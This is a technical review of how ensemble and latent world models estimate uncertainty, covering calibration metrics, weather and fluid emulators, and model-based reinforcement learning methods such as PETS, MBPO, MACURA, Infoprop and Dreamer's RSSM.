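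Compression caused much of flow matching's poor coverage. When Greenbury and colleagues trained it on the full grid instead of the latent code, its coverage became comparable to that of the CRPS ensembles. When they tested stronger compression on the smoke, flow matching's coverage and accuracy got worse. Ensembles trained with CRPS in latent space usually kept their coverage, but the one for the quantum fluid collapsed. Many robot world models also predict in a latent space, so by analogy their coverage needs checking after decoding.

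In some CRPS runs, coverage deteriorated while the validation loss was still improving. Greenbury and colleagues therefore used an interval score to choose which version of each network to keep. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. Coverage alone would have been a poor criterion. On Gray–Scott, a network trained on squared error, with spread produced by randomly disabling units, had a coverage gap of only 0.06 but ten times the error of the CRPS ensemble.

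### Trajectory length and the weight on spread

In *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, Ephrati and Woodfield (2025) studied how training choices affect ensemble spread. They used the version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Their forecast model keeps the equations for the slow variables and replaces the fast ones with a learned random force. They trained this force to minimize CRPS over trajectories of 2 to 200 steps, using 20 ensemble members that started from the exact state. One step corresponds to about 36 minutes of weather, so 200 steps cover about five days.

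The model learned little from very short trajectories, because error and spread are still small two steps after a perfect start. With the simpler of two kinds of random force, the loss barely fell during two-step training. Training on eight steps gave more accurate forecasts than training on two, and training on 32 gave about the same accuracy as eight. Training became unstable at 128 and 200 steps. In a chaotic system, a tiny change in the model's parameters can greatly change the end of a long trajectory, which makes the training signal erratic.

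Two kinds of random force trained on the same score were calibrated differently. The one whose strength didn't depend on the current state gave too much spread at every lead time up to ten days, while the state-dependent one gave too little for roughly the first five to seven days. A proper score favours the best forecast a model can produce, but it can't ensure the right spread at every step when the form of the noise is restricted.

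When Ephrati and Woodfield added a random error to the starting state of each ensemble, the spread stayed much the same, but the error of the state-dependent model grew faster for about the first four days. The model's learned noise represented the missing fast variables, and nothing in the ensemble represented the error in the starting state.

They then reduced the weight α on the spread term of the CRPS, where α = 1 gives the ordinary score and α = 0 leaves only the members' average error. A simple calculation shows how strongly this weight should matter. For a large ensemble with normally distributed members and outcomes that share the same centre, the expected loss is lowest when

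spread / correct spread = α / √(2 − α²)

A weight of 0.9 therefore favours a spread of only 83% of the correct value, and a weight of 0.5 favours 38%.

In the experiment, lower weights on the spread term had an effect in the same direction, narrowing the state-dependent model's ensemble, which already had too little spread at short lead times. They also increased the error of the ensemble mean, so the spread term improved accuracy as well as calibration. In the test with the faster hidden variables, ensembles trained with small weights began narrow but later became wider than the one trained with full weight. Ephrati and Woodfield attribute this to greater sensitivity to small disturbances. Tuning the weight to correct the spread at one lead time can therefore make it worse at another.

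### A ratio near one by accident

The state-dependent model's ratio of spread to error must have passed through one when the model stopped being overconfident, so a developer who checked only that lead time would have called the model calibrated. *TORNADO* (Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï et al., 2026) describes a clearer case, in which a rival to the paper's own model starts with too much spread.

TORNADO predicts the next latent code by moving the current one along a partly random path. The network learns both the average movement and how much noise to add, which depends on the current state. The comparison methods are diffusion, flow matching and stochastic interpolants. Stochastic interpolants also follow a random path, but add noise on a fixed schedule. All four methods use the same encoder and main network, with five network evaluations per step and 16 ensemble members.

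The results below cover the first 20 steps of rollouts on Kolmogorov flow, a chaotic two-dimensional fluid driven by a wave-shaped force.

| Method | Mean squared error | CRPS | Spread-skill ratio | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORNADO | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.765 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Stochastic interpolants | 0.220 | 0.224 | 1.921 | 99% | 2.04 |
| Diffusion | 0.178 | 0.188 | 0.533 | 63% | 0.52 |
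| Flow matching | 0.107 | 0.163 | 0.225 | 28% | 0.16 |

TORNADO is somewhat overconfident, although ensemble size may again explain part of its low coverage. Stochastic interpolants have almost twice as much spread as their error justifies. The squared error starts rising sharply around step 20. In rollouts continued to step 50, the ratio of spread to error for stochastic interpolants moves towards one because the growing error partly offsets the excess spread. Mifsut Benet and colleagues warn that this does not mean the method has learned to estimate uncertainty better at long lead times.

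For example, suppose an ensemble's spread stays at 0.6 while its error grows from 0.3 at step 20 to 0.6 at step 35 and 0.9 at step 50. The ratio of spread to error falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.67. The ensemble looks calibrated at step 35 only because the growing error happens to equal the constant spread at that step.

The ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error can also reach one because the spread has saturated. In *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026), differences in the starting state control early spread, but the spread later levels off at the system's natural variability. The ratio can then be one even if the early spread was wrong, and a climatological forecast has the same ratio.

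### Checks that expose the accident

The easiest check is to plot the spread-skill ratio from the first step, alongside CRPS skill against climatology. The ratio stays near one if the ensemble is calibrated, but if the match is accidental, it passes through one or reaches it only when the error saturates.

A rank histogram can show whether an ensemble has too much or too little spread, which a single calibration error does not. In the first 20 steps of Kolmogorov flow, stochastic interpolants and diffusion had similar calibration errors (0.106 and 0.095), but the histogram for stochastic interpolants was humped, from too much spread, while the one for diffusion was U-shaped, from too little.

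Another check is whether the ensemble spread is larger where the error is larger. Mifsut Benet and colleagues sorted points in the latent code into three equal groups by the size of their error over the first ten steps. They then divided the ensemble variance by the squared error in each group.

| Group | TORNADO | Stochastic interpolants | Calibrated ensemble with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
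| Smallest errors | 15.0 | 111.4 | 16.6 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 14.8 | 2.0 |
| Largest errors | 0.34 | 2.70 | 0.41 |

The last column gives the target for each group, calculated for a large ensemble predicting a single quantity. The target is not always one because some errors are small by luck even when the uncertainty is large. By this measure, TORNADO is close to calibrated, while stochastic interpolants have about seven times too much variance in every group. An ensemble with constant spread could also match the last column, so it is necessary to check whether the variance changes between groups. TORNADO's variance was 3.5 times as large in the group with the largest errors as in the group with the smallest. Sorting by spread instead of error, as weather forecasters do, avoids the effect of luck.

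At long lead times, researchers can also compare the overall statistics of the flow. Mifsut Benet and colleagues compared distributions of total enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls, in 20-step windows up to step 100. TORNADO's distribution was the closest to the true one in every window.

An ensemble can have the right total spread but the wrong patterns of variation. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran ensembles of 256 nearby starting states through both learned models and the true simulator of Kolmogorov flow in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* Most of the models roughly reproduced how the total spread grew, but between steps 50 and 90 their main patterns of variation differed substantially from the simulator's. Some models also had the right overall frequency of extreme events only because overestimates from some starting states cancelled underestimates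 from others.

An ensemble can also have calibrated spread at each point but too much spread in its area averages. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), each member of a weather ensemble keeps one altered set of network weights for the whole forecast. In the GraphCast version, spread at individual points remained calibrated, but the spread-skill ratio for averages over the whole map reached 3.2 after ten days, because each member shifted values across the map in the same direction. By analogy, a robot ensemble in which each member keeps its own network throughout a rollout needs its spread checked for total distance travelled as well as for each step.

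One further check needs the simulator itself. If F is the true dynamics, f the learned model, x the true state and x̂ the predicted state, then

error(k+1) = [f(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x)]

The first bracket is the new error the model makes from the state it has reached. To measure it, Li and colleagues restarted the true simulator from each predicted state. Over the first 100 steps, one model had the smallest rollout error of those tested, but some of its rollouts blew up after step 140. In the worst-affected case, the rollouts that later blew up had almost the same total error between steps 60 and 100 as the stable ones, but consistently larger new errors. A developer can run this test in a robot simulator, but can't put a real robot into every state its model predicts.

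### Actions, hidden state and contact

No agent chooses actions in these experiments. Greenbury and colleagues vary settings such as buoyancy between simulations but hold them fixed within each one. The results therefore can't show whether spread widens when a planner tries an unfamiliar sequence of actions, or whether predictions stay calibrated when the planner favors plans with overestimated scores. *DiffusionRollout* (2026) uses spread to choose which predicted frames to feed back into the model, not which actions to take.

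Most of the learned models also receive the complete state. The Lorenz-96 study is a partial exception because its forecast model doesn't receive the fast variables. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) also tests ensembles when part of the system is hidden, and compares their mean and variance with the true values. But the effects of hidden variables that fluctuate quickly partly average out over a rollout, while a constant unknown, such as the weight of a box that a robot is pushing, can bias every step in the same direction.

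None of the systems contains colliding solid bodies, and contact can make an error jump instead of growing gradually. Suppose a ball hits the floor at 2 m/s and bounces back at the same speed. If the model predicts the impact one step late, its velocity error during that step is 4 m/s, even if it was accurate until then. An ensemble can represent this jump only if the ball bounces earlier in some members than in others, and smooth flows do not test whether it does.

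## Control experiments with ensembles of dynamics models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, for example a point for every metre a robot walks. The total reward is the *return*, and the rule by which the agent chooses actions is its *policy*. Since 2018, researchers have used ensembles of networks to help agents learn from less data. They usually judge the result by return, which is only indirect evidence about the ensemble's uncertainty estimates because it depends on the whole learning system. Most of their experiments use simulated robots whose state is a list of positions, angles and speeds. Unlike the fluid simulations, these experiments include an agent that chooses actions and can exploit the model's mistakes.

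### Planning with several networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, and most later methods use the same kind of ensemble. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random sample of the agent's recorded steps, in which some steps repeat and others are missing. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, which allows the usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

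To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS starts many *particles*, the members of its ensemble, from the current state. At each step it draws every particle's next state from one network's predicted distribution. The planner averages the reward over the particles, chooses the best sequence it has found, carries out only its first action, and then plans again.

PETS has two schemes for assigning networks to particles. TS1 picks a network at random for every particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle with one network for the whole rollout. Chua and colleagues note that TS∞ matches the true dynamics in staying the same over time, and that it keeps epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separable.

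The choice affects how quickly the spread grows. Suppose each network moves the robot too far or not far enough by a constant amount per step, these amounts have standard deviation s across the networks, and the dynamics do not amplify errors. After H steps,

spread with TS∞ = H × s
spread with TS1 = √H × s

because random switching lets the networks' errors partly cancel. Both schemes have the same spread at step one, but at step 25 the spread is 25s with TS∞ and 5s with TS1. If the model's real error is just as persistent, TS1 has only a fifth of the spread it needs. If the real errors are independent from step to step, √H is the right growth. A one-step calibration test cannot distinguish these cases.

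On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO, which both learn without a model. This result tests the ensemble's mean more than its spread. If the reward is proportional to forward speed, doubling every particle's distance from the mean speed does not change the average reward, so the planner chooses the same actions. The spread affects the choice only where the reward is not proportional to the state, for example where a robot that falls loses all further reward.

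### Short rollouts, penalties and forced stops

MBPO, the method from *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), uses the model to produce training data instead of plans. It starts from a state the agent has visited, follows the current policy in the model for k steps, and trains a model-free learner on the predicted steps. Errors can therefore accumulate over only k steps. Like TS1, MBPO picks a random network at every step. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) ran MBPO with a k that rose during training from 1 to 15 on a one-legged hopper and from 1 to 25 on a humanoid.

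The MBPO paper proves that the real return is at least the return in the branched rollouts minus a penalty. The penalty depends on k, on the model's error and on how far the policy has changed since it collected the data. The simplest version requires the model's error under the new policy, but ordinary training controls the error only on data from the old one. Frauenknecht and colleagues derive a related bound for rollouts that stay where the model is accurate:

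real return ≥ return in the model − 2 × r_max × the sum, for t = 0 to T, of γᵗ × (t + 1) × Δ

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Δ is the largest one-step model error in the accurate region, measured as the biggest gap between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the penalty after 10 steps is 1.0 out of a possible return of 9.6. After 100 steps it is 54 out of a possible 63, which makes the guarantee almost useless. The bound is therefore most useful for short rollouts. It also contains the true model error, which the agent has to estimate from the ensemble.

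The estimate matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed recording and cannot try out its policy to discover mistakes. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where u is the uncertainty of the prediction for state s and action a, and λ is now a weight instead of a growth rate. The paper proves that the learned policy does about as well as the best policy that keeps to states with small u, provided that u is an upper bound on the model's error. In practice, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out, u comes from ensemble heuristics. Methods of this kind typically use disagreement, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning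 Work* (2025) applies the same penalty to the world model of a real robot.

*MOReL* (2020) stops the rollout instead. It labels each state-action pair as known or unknown, and sends any rollout that reaches an unknown pair to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and which the rollout cannot leave. In the practical version, described in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pair is unknown if any two networks disagree by more than a threshold.

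Neither method requires the uncertainty to have the right scale. Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 with u = 4, and plan B has a predicted reward of 8 with u = 1. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 6 and 7, so the agent chooses B. If the ensemble is ten times too confident, u is 0.4 and 0.1, but λ = 10 gives the same penalised rewards. A developer who tunes λ for the highest return can therefore correct a tenfold error in scale without noticing. MOReL requires only the right ranking, because any signal that ranks the state-action pairs in the same order gives the same division into known and unknown once the developer has adjusted the threshold.

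These methods do depend on ranking, which *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested directly. It compared several penalties with the true error of the dynamics along model rollouts, and some existing penalties tracked the error surprisingly well. The test covers ranking but not scale, which λ sets separately. Longer rollouts combined with larger penalties usually improved returns. Successful penalties could also be small for states far from the recorded data. This can be appropriate, because a model can be accurate in unfamiliar states if the same physics applies there.

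### Rules for ending a rollout

MBPO uses the same rollout length everywhere, although a model may be accurate for a robot standing upright and poor for one that is stumbling. Frauenknecht and colleagues developed MACURA to set the length from the ensemble:

1. Start from a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, and draw the next state from a randomly chosen network.
2. Compare the predictions of every pair of networks and average the results to get the uncertainty u.
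3. After the first step of all the parallel rollouts, take the 95th percentile of u. Average it with the percentiles from earlier rounds and multiply by a factor ξ to get the threshold.
4. Keep the predicted step if u is below the threshold. Otherwise discard it and end the rollout.
5. End every rollout after ten steps at the latest.

The second step compares predictions using a distance between normal distributions. If two networks predict the same variance σ² and means that are δ apart, this distance is δ²/(8σ²). For means 2 cm apart, the distance is 0.5 if both networks predict a standard deviation of 1 cm, but only 0.125 if both predict 2 cm. The model will therefore look more reliable if its networks overestimate the randomness of the world.

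Because the threshold is computed from u, multiplying every u by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten and leave every rollout unchanged. MACURA's returns therefore provide no evidence about the scale of u, but they do depend on its ranking. On a pendulum with known dynamics, u was low where the model was accurate, while the measure from an older method, M2AC, was also low in some places where the model was wrong. When Frauenknecht and colleagues used M2AC's measure in MACURA, learning on the humanoid task diverged.

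The ten-step limit is necessary because u covers only one step. All the networks predict from the same predicted state, so u does not include the error already in that state. For example, suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dynamics increase existing errors by 2% per step. Then u could stay constant while the typical accumulated error grows to 0.35 after 10 steps and 3.6 after 100.

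Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with Infoprop, which keeps a running total. For a single state variable, each step works as follows:

1. Combine the networks' predictions into one mean m and one variance A, which estimates the randomness of the world.
2. Compute D, the variance of the networks' means around m, which estimates the model's error.
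3. Draw a candidate c from a randomly chosen network, as PETS does.
4. Treat c as a noisy measurement of the true next state. With K = A/(A + D), draw the next state from a normal distribution with mean m + K(c − m) and variance (1 − K)A.
5. Compute the entropy of this distribution, in bits, as the information lost to model error. End the rollout if the loss at this step, or the total loss so far, exceeds its limit.

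If the networks agree, D is zero and K is one, so the next state is c. If A is 1 cm² and D is 3 cm², PETS draws states with a variance of 4 cm². In Infoprop, K is then 0.25, and the variance of the next state is 0.25² × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1 cm², which is equal to A, the variance from the world's randomness alone. The model's error does not widen the rollouts and appears only in the running total.

Infoprop sets both limits after each round of training, using one-step predictions on recorded data. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of the losses, and the limit for the total is 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is half a bit, the total limit is 50 bits, and a rollout that loses one bit per step lasts 50 steps. Infoprop applies the limits to each state variable separately and ends the rollout when the loss for any variable exceeds either limit.

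By the standards of weather forecasting, these rollouts are overconfident by design. If D describes the model's error correctly, outcomes have a variance of 4 cm² around m while the rollouts have a variance of 1 cm², which gives a spread-skill ratio of 0.5. This is reasonable for Infoprop's purpose, because training data should contain the randomness of the world but not the model's error. It relies on the assumption that the networks' combined prediction has no bias.

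The paper tests the rollouts by comparing their distribution with that of real experience. When all three methods were allowed to run for 100 steps on the hopper, MBPO's rollouts spread far too widely. MACURA's were better at first but became inconsistent over long horizons, while Infoprop's remained close to the real distribution. This tests the model more directly than a return does, but it compares whole distributions of a single state variable, not individual forecasts with their outcomes. Climatology would also pass this test, because random draws from past experience have the right distribution whatever the starting state.

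### Weighting steps and scheduling training

With a threshold, a prediction just below it counts as fully reliable and one just above it as useless. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that keeps every predicted step but gives uncertain ones less weight when the agent learns from them. The method uses seven networks, each with random numbers as an extra input, so a single network can predict either that a foot grips or that it slips, instead of an average of the two.

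WIMLE trains each network by drawing four predictions for a recorded step and correcting only the closest one. This loss is not a proper score, so minimizing it does not guarantee the correct spread. If the quantity and the predictions are both normally distributed, the loss is lowest at zero spread with one prediction and at about 1.7 times the correct spread with very many.

The uncertainty σ is the standard deviation of the predictions across all networks and random inputs, averaged over the reward and the state variables. It includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The weight of a predicted step is

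weight = 1/(σ + 1)

so a step with σ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.91 and one with σ = 1 has a weight of 0.50. If every σ were ten times larger, the weights would be 0.50 and 0.09. The scale therefore affects learning, which it does not in MACURA. However, the weights are much more even than the theory in the paper recommends. For a simple linear learner, the best weight is proportional to 1/σ², which would give the first step 100 times the weight of the second instead of 1.8 times. The theory also assumes unbiased errors, so the weights reduce noise but do not correct a mistake that all seven networks share.

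Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 simulated tasks. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, WIMLE solved 8 of 14, while the model-free methods SimbaV2 and BRO solved 5 and 4. When they gave all steps a weight of one on a humanoid running task, WIMLE learned more slowly, and early in training it could be slower than learning with no model. Only the weights differed between the two versions of WIMLE, so the slowdown is good evidence that σ contains useful information.

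The evidence for calibration is weaker. The weights began high, fell as the first data arrived, and rose again as the model improved. Aghabozorgi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was becoming calibrated, but rising weights show only that the spread was shrinking, and calibration requires the errors to shrink in proportion. They also used short rollouts, choosing a length of up to eight steps for each task, although performance on one hurdle task remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps.

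Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, use disagreement earlier, to train the world model itself. Their network has five output heads and learns from simulated recordings of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. After a warm-up phase, they set a threshold equal to the typical disagreement at step two. From then on, each training rollout ends at the first step, from step four onwards, where the average disagreement reaches that threshold. Rollouts are short at first and lengthen towards 32 steps as disagreement between the heads falls.

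| Training rollouts | Error in 32-step test | Error in 160-step test | Rollout steps needed to match the 32-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Length set by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

On this scale, always predicting the average of the data would give an error of about 1. The adaptive method had the lowest error in the long test and needed 72% fewer rollout steps than training on 32 steps throughout.

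To find where this benefit came from, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from the adaptive runs, then trained new models with the same sequence of lengths but without using disagreement. The new models were as accurate as the adaptively trained ones at every lead time, within the variation between runs. The gain therefore came from moving gradually from short to long rollouts, and disagreement was a convenient way to find a good schedule. They also state that their threshold is not calibrated for coverage.

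The scale of such a signal can be quite arbitrary. In the same study, the researchers also replaced the five heads with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random units in a single network and measures how much its predictions vary. When they raised the fraction of disabled units from 0.1 to 0.8, the threshold given by the same rule on the same data rose from 0.083 to 0.385.

### Agent ensembles beside weather ensembles

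Weather ensembles represent errors in both the starting state and the model. The next table applies the same division to agents. This is an analogy, because the agent methods were not designed as weather-style forecasts.

| Ensemble | Starting state | Random dynamics | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Varied | Stochastic physics | One basic model |
| AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's learned ensemble | Varied | Random inputs to the network | One network |
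| Huge ensemble of Mahesh and colleagues | Varied | None | 29 networks |
| PETS | Same for all particles | Draws from predicted distributions | Five networks, switched or fixed |
| MBPO and MACURA | Recorded state, taken as exact | Draws from predicted distributions | Several networks, switched at each step |
| Infoprop | Recorded state, taken as exact | Draws with the estimated randomness of the world | Disagreement limits the length but does not widen the spread |
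| WIMLE | Recorded state, taken as exact | Random inputs to the networks | Seven networks |
| Adaptive truncation | 32 recorded steps, taken as exact | Each head predicts a variance | Five heads on one shared network |

None of the agent methods in the table perturbs the starting state. MOPO and MOReL don't either; they modify the rewards and the predicted transitions. MBPO and its successors start rollouts from many recorded states, but this is like issuing forecasts for many different days, and it doesn't represent uncertainty about the state on any one day.

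This omission does no harm on the benchmarks, because the simulator gives the agent its exact state, but it could matter a great deal on a real robot. Suppose a camera locates a robot with a typical error of 2 cm, and the model adds an independent error of 0.5 cm at every step. A large ensemble that represents the model's error perfectly but treats the camera reading as exact has a spread-skill ratio of 0.24 at step 1, 0.71 at step 16 and 0.93 at step 100. The shortfall is largest at short lead times, as in the weather forecasts that Mahesh and colleagues started from a single analysis, and MBPO-style rollouts use only short lead times.

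Perturbing the measured state by the known sensor error would be an easy remedy, but the perturbed states must be physically possible for the robot. Independent noise on every joint could put a foot below the floor, and the model would then predict a violent correction that the real robot never makes.

### What a higher return shows about calibration

In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) give the most direct evidence that calibration can improve decisions. They add one stage to an existing method. After each round of experience, they hold out part of the data, train the model on the rest, and use the held-out part to learn a correction from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. For example, if outcomes fall below the model's 90% mark only 75% of the time, the correction relabels that mark as 75%. The agent then plans with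 the corrected model.

On half-cheetah, the corrected system needed 50% fewer samples than PETS, the previous leading method. In a separate test of single decisions, an agent made 2,000 choices between options with uncertain rewards, each time choosing the option with the highest predicted reward plus a multiple of the stated uncertainty. Recalibration made almost no difference on two artificial datasets that matched the agent's assumptions. On four real datasets it raised the total reward, from 208 to 604 in the largest case, where the best possible total was 1,200. One would expect this pattern if recalibration helps by correcting a model whose assumptions are wrong.

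Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy, but such a model may not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose pushing a box from the left succeeds 90% of the time and pushing from the right 10%, and the recorded data contain equal numbers of both. A model that predicts 50% for every push is calibrated on these data and gives the correct average success rate for the policy that produced them, but a planner can't use it to choose a side. The correction also applies to single steps, so it would not fix a rollout scheme such as TS1 if the model's errors persist from step to step.

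A method with higher returns is not necessarily better calibrated, even if better calibration raises returns, because some changes that improve the model's data make returns worse. In a test of Infoprop on the hopper, Frauenknecht and colleagues lowered the limit on the loss per step from the standard 99th percentile to the 97th. This gave the best data of the three settings they compared, but unstable returns. Raising the limit to the 99.99th percentile let in worse data but made learning more stable than the standard setting. A developer who chose the limit by return would have chosen less accurate rollouts. MACURA also became unstable when its threshold was too strict. The researchers suspect that in both cases of instability the learner overfits to the filtered data.

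Other parts of the system can also account for a higher return. MACURA explores with random actions correlated over time, whereas the MBPO baseline in the main comparison acted without exploration noise. Removing the noise from MACURA substantially reduced its performance on the humanoid task, so part of its lead over MBPO may have come from exploration.

Short rollouts do not reveal failures at longer lead times. Singh's teacher-forced model, for example, stopped beating persistence only at step 29, so an agent trained on ten-step rollouts would not encounter that failure and could still earn an excellent return. These agents use a separate network, the *value function*, to estimate the reward after the rollout ends. A good value function can therefore produce a high return even if the model is unreliable after a few steps.

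Comparing the model's predicted return with the return the policy then achieves is more informative. Zymla and colleagues did this with a MOPO-style penalty on their four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy achieved a higher reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. The gap between predicted and simulated returns shrank as they increased λ, which is evidence that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the model. But a larger λ also lowered the policy's reward in the model, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better policy. A smaller gap also does not establish calibration, because errors in different parts of a rollout can cancel in the total.

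Proper verification takes little effort with a simulator. A developer can restart the simulator from recorded states, apply the actions from each saved rollout, and compute CRPS, coverage and the spread-skill ratio at every lead time. The test should include both plans that the agent selected and random ones, scored separately, to capture the effect of the planner's choices.

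## Experiments on latent and video world models

Most of the control methods above predict positions, angles and speeds, which researchers can check directly against a simulator. A robot that relies on a camera usually plans with a compressed code, or latent state, so the model's uncertainty estimate applies to that code. The members of an ensemble can predict nearly the same next code even when the position it represents is far from the robot's real one.

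### How an RSSM predicts

The recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, is the world model of the Dreamer family of agents, which learn their policies from imagined rollouts. Its latent state has two parts. The *recurrent state* h is a memory that the network updates by a fixed calculation, and the *stochastic state* z is a random draw that represents what the memory leaves open. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Du, Song and colleagues (2026) use in *ELVIS*, one step is

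h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))
prior: z(t) drawn from p(z | h(t))
posterior: z(t) drawn from q(z | h(t), o(t))

where a is the action and o is the camera image. The *prior* predicts z before the image arrives, and the *posterior* uses the image to correct it. For example, while a robot's arm hides a cup, the prior may spread over several positions for the cup. When the arm moves away, the posterior settles on one.

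Training minimises the error in reconstructing the image and the reward from the latent state, plus a penalty for the gap between posterior and prior. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation σ and their means are δ apart, the penalty is δ²/(2σ²). In a rollout there are no new images, so the model draws every z from the prior and feeds it back in. In training, each of the prior's predictions starts from a state that real images have corrected, so the prior learns much as a network does under teacher forcing.

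### What sampling leaves out

Drawing z several times from the same starting state takes little compute and gives an ensemble of different futures. The ensemble's spread represents aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty, because every draw comes from the same network. Suppose a robot has pushed boxes only on wood, where they slide 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. On ice, the prior may still predict 10 ± 1 cm when the box actually slides 40 cm. A thousand draws would estimate the 1 cm more precisely but would not reveal the 30 cm error.

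*Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a robot system that draws several samples of the latent state at each step and ends the rollout when their variance exceeds a threshold, or after ten steps at the latest. High variance can indicate a collision with several possible outcomes, but the variance may stay low if the model has learned to predict the wrong outcome with high confidence.

Even the aleatoric part can be badly calibrated. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested six video models on scenes with known odds, such as a die roll or a ball falling through rows of pegs, using 32 generated videos for each combination of model and scene. Of the 44 combinations with enough usable videos, 28 differed significantly from the true odds, usually because the model produced a few outcomes too often. All 32 of Veo 3.1's dice landed on the same face. These results are like underdispersed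 ensembles in weather forecasting. Good calibration in one scene did not carry over to others. HappyHorse, for example, sent a ball left and right equally often at a fork but was among the worst models on dice. With only 32 videos per combination, the test can detect only large miscalibration, so the other 16 combinations may also be miscalibrated.

A single sample can also lose information that the model has. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) recovered the quantity that mattered for the task from the posterior's full set of probabilities in DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. A sampled state, the most likely state and the recurrent state all failed the same test, and using up to 1,024 samples did not close the gap. A developer who decodes only sampled states may therefore blame the dynamics for information lost in sampling.

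Researchers add an ensemble of latent predictors to measure epistemic uncertainty. The best-known version is Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020. Several networks predict the next latent state from the same current state and action, and the agent is rewarded for exploring where their predictions disagree. It therefore seeks out situations that its model has not yet learned. MOPO instead subtracts uncertainty from the reward. Both methods rely on disagreement being high where the model is wrong.

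### Disagreement that fades while error grows

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement in an RSSM tracks the error of a whole rollout. Their four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and controlling a running cheetah, a hopper and a walker. For each task, they trained agents from five random seeds, with both normally distributed and categorical stochastic states. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured disagreement as the difference between the predicted distributions.

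To measure physical error, Berger and colleagues added a decoder that converts the latent state into the robot's physical state. Adding the decoder had a negligible effect on the agents' performance. They then carried out the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the decoded body positions with the real ones.

For each trained model, they treated the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. In the imagined rollouts, the model drew every state from the prior. In a comparison set, it corrected the state with a real image before every one-step prediction.

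Physical error grew in the imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. In those from unfamiliar starts, it began high and quickly fell to the familiar level while physical error kept growing. An agent that trusted disagreement as a signal would have become more confident as its predictions got worse. In the comparison set, predictions from familiar starts remained accurate, and those from unfamiliar starts improved as images arrived.

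Imagined rollouts also systematically overestimated the reward. Berger and colleagues compared the imagined rewards with those that the same actions earned in the simulator, using 1,000 random starts for each trained model. Rollouts corrected by images predicted the reward accurately.

Berger and colleagues attribute both results to an *attractor*, a region of latent space that the model's transitions pull its rollouts towards. Training data cover this region well, so the predictors agree there. The region also seems to coincide with successful behaviour, which would explain the high rewards. For example, a cheetah that has fallen on its back might resume running in the model but stay on its back in the simulator.

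The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional maps of the latent states, in which rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of familiar ones. Berger and colleagues caution that this analysis is qualitative and its results are not definitive. They contrast the RSSM with Infoprop's ensemble, which predicts the physical state directly. The ensemble's rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, with high uncertainty. However, the ensemble modelled a different version of the cheetah task, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of using a latent state.

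The mismatch between disagreement and error is better established than its cause. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement there was extreme, so it was likely to fall somewhat afterwards anyway. Disagreement also covers only one step, as in MACURA, so it leaves out any error already in the latent state. In a model of physical states, accumulated error often carries the rollout into unfamiliar states, where one-step disagreement also rises. An attractor would explain why disagreement does not rise in this way in the RSSM.

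The rewards could also be high because the agent trains its policy to score well in the model, which has the same effect as picking the best-looking of 20 plans.

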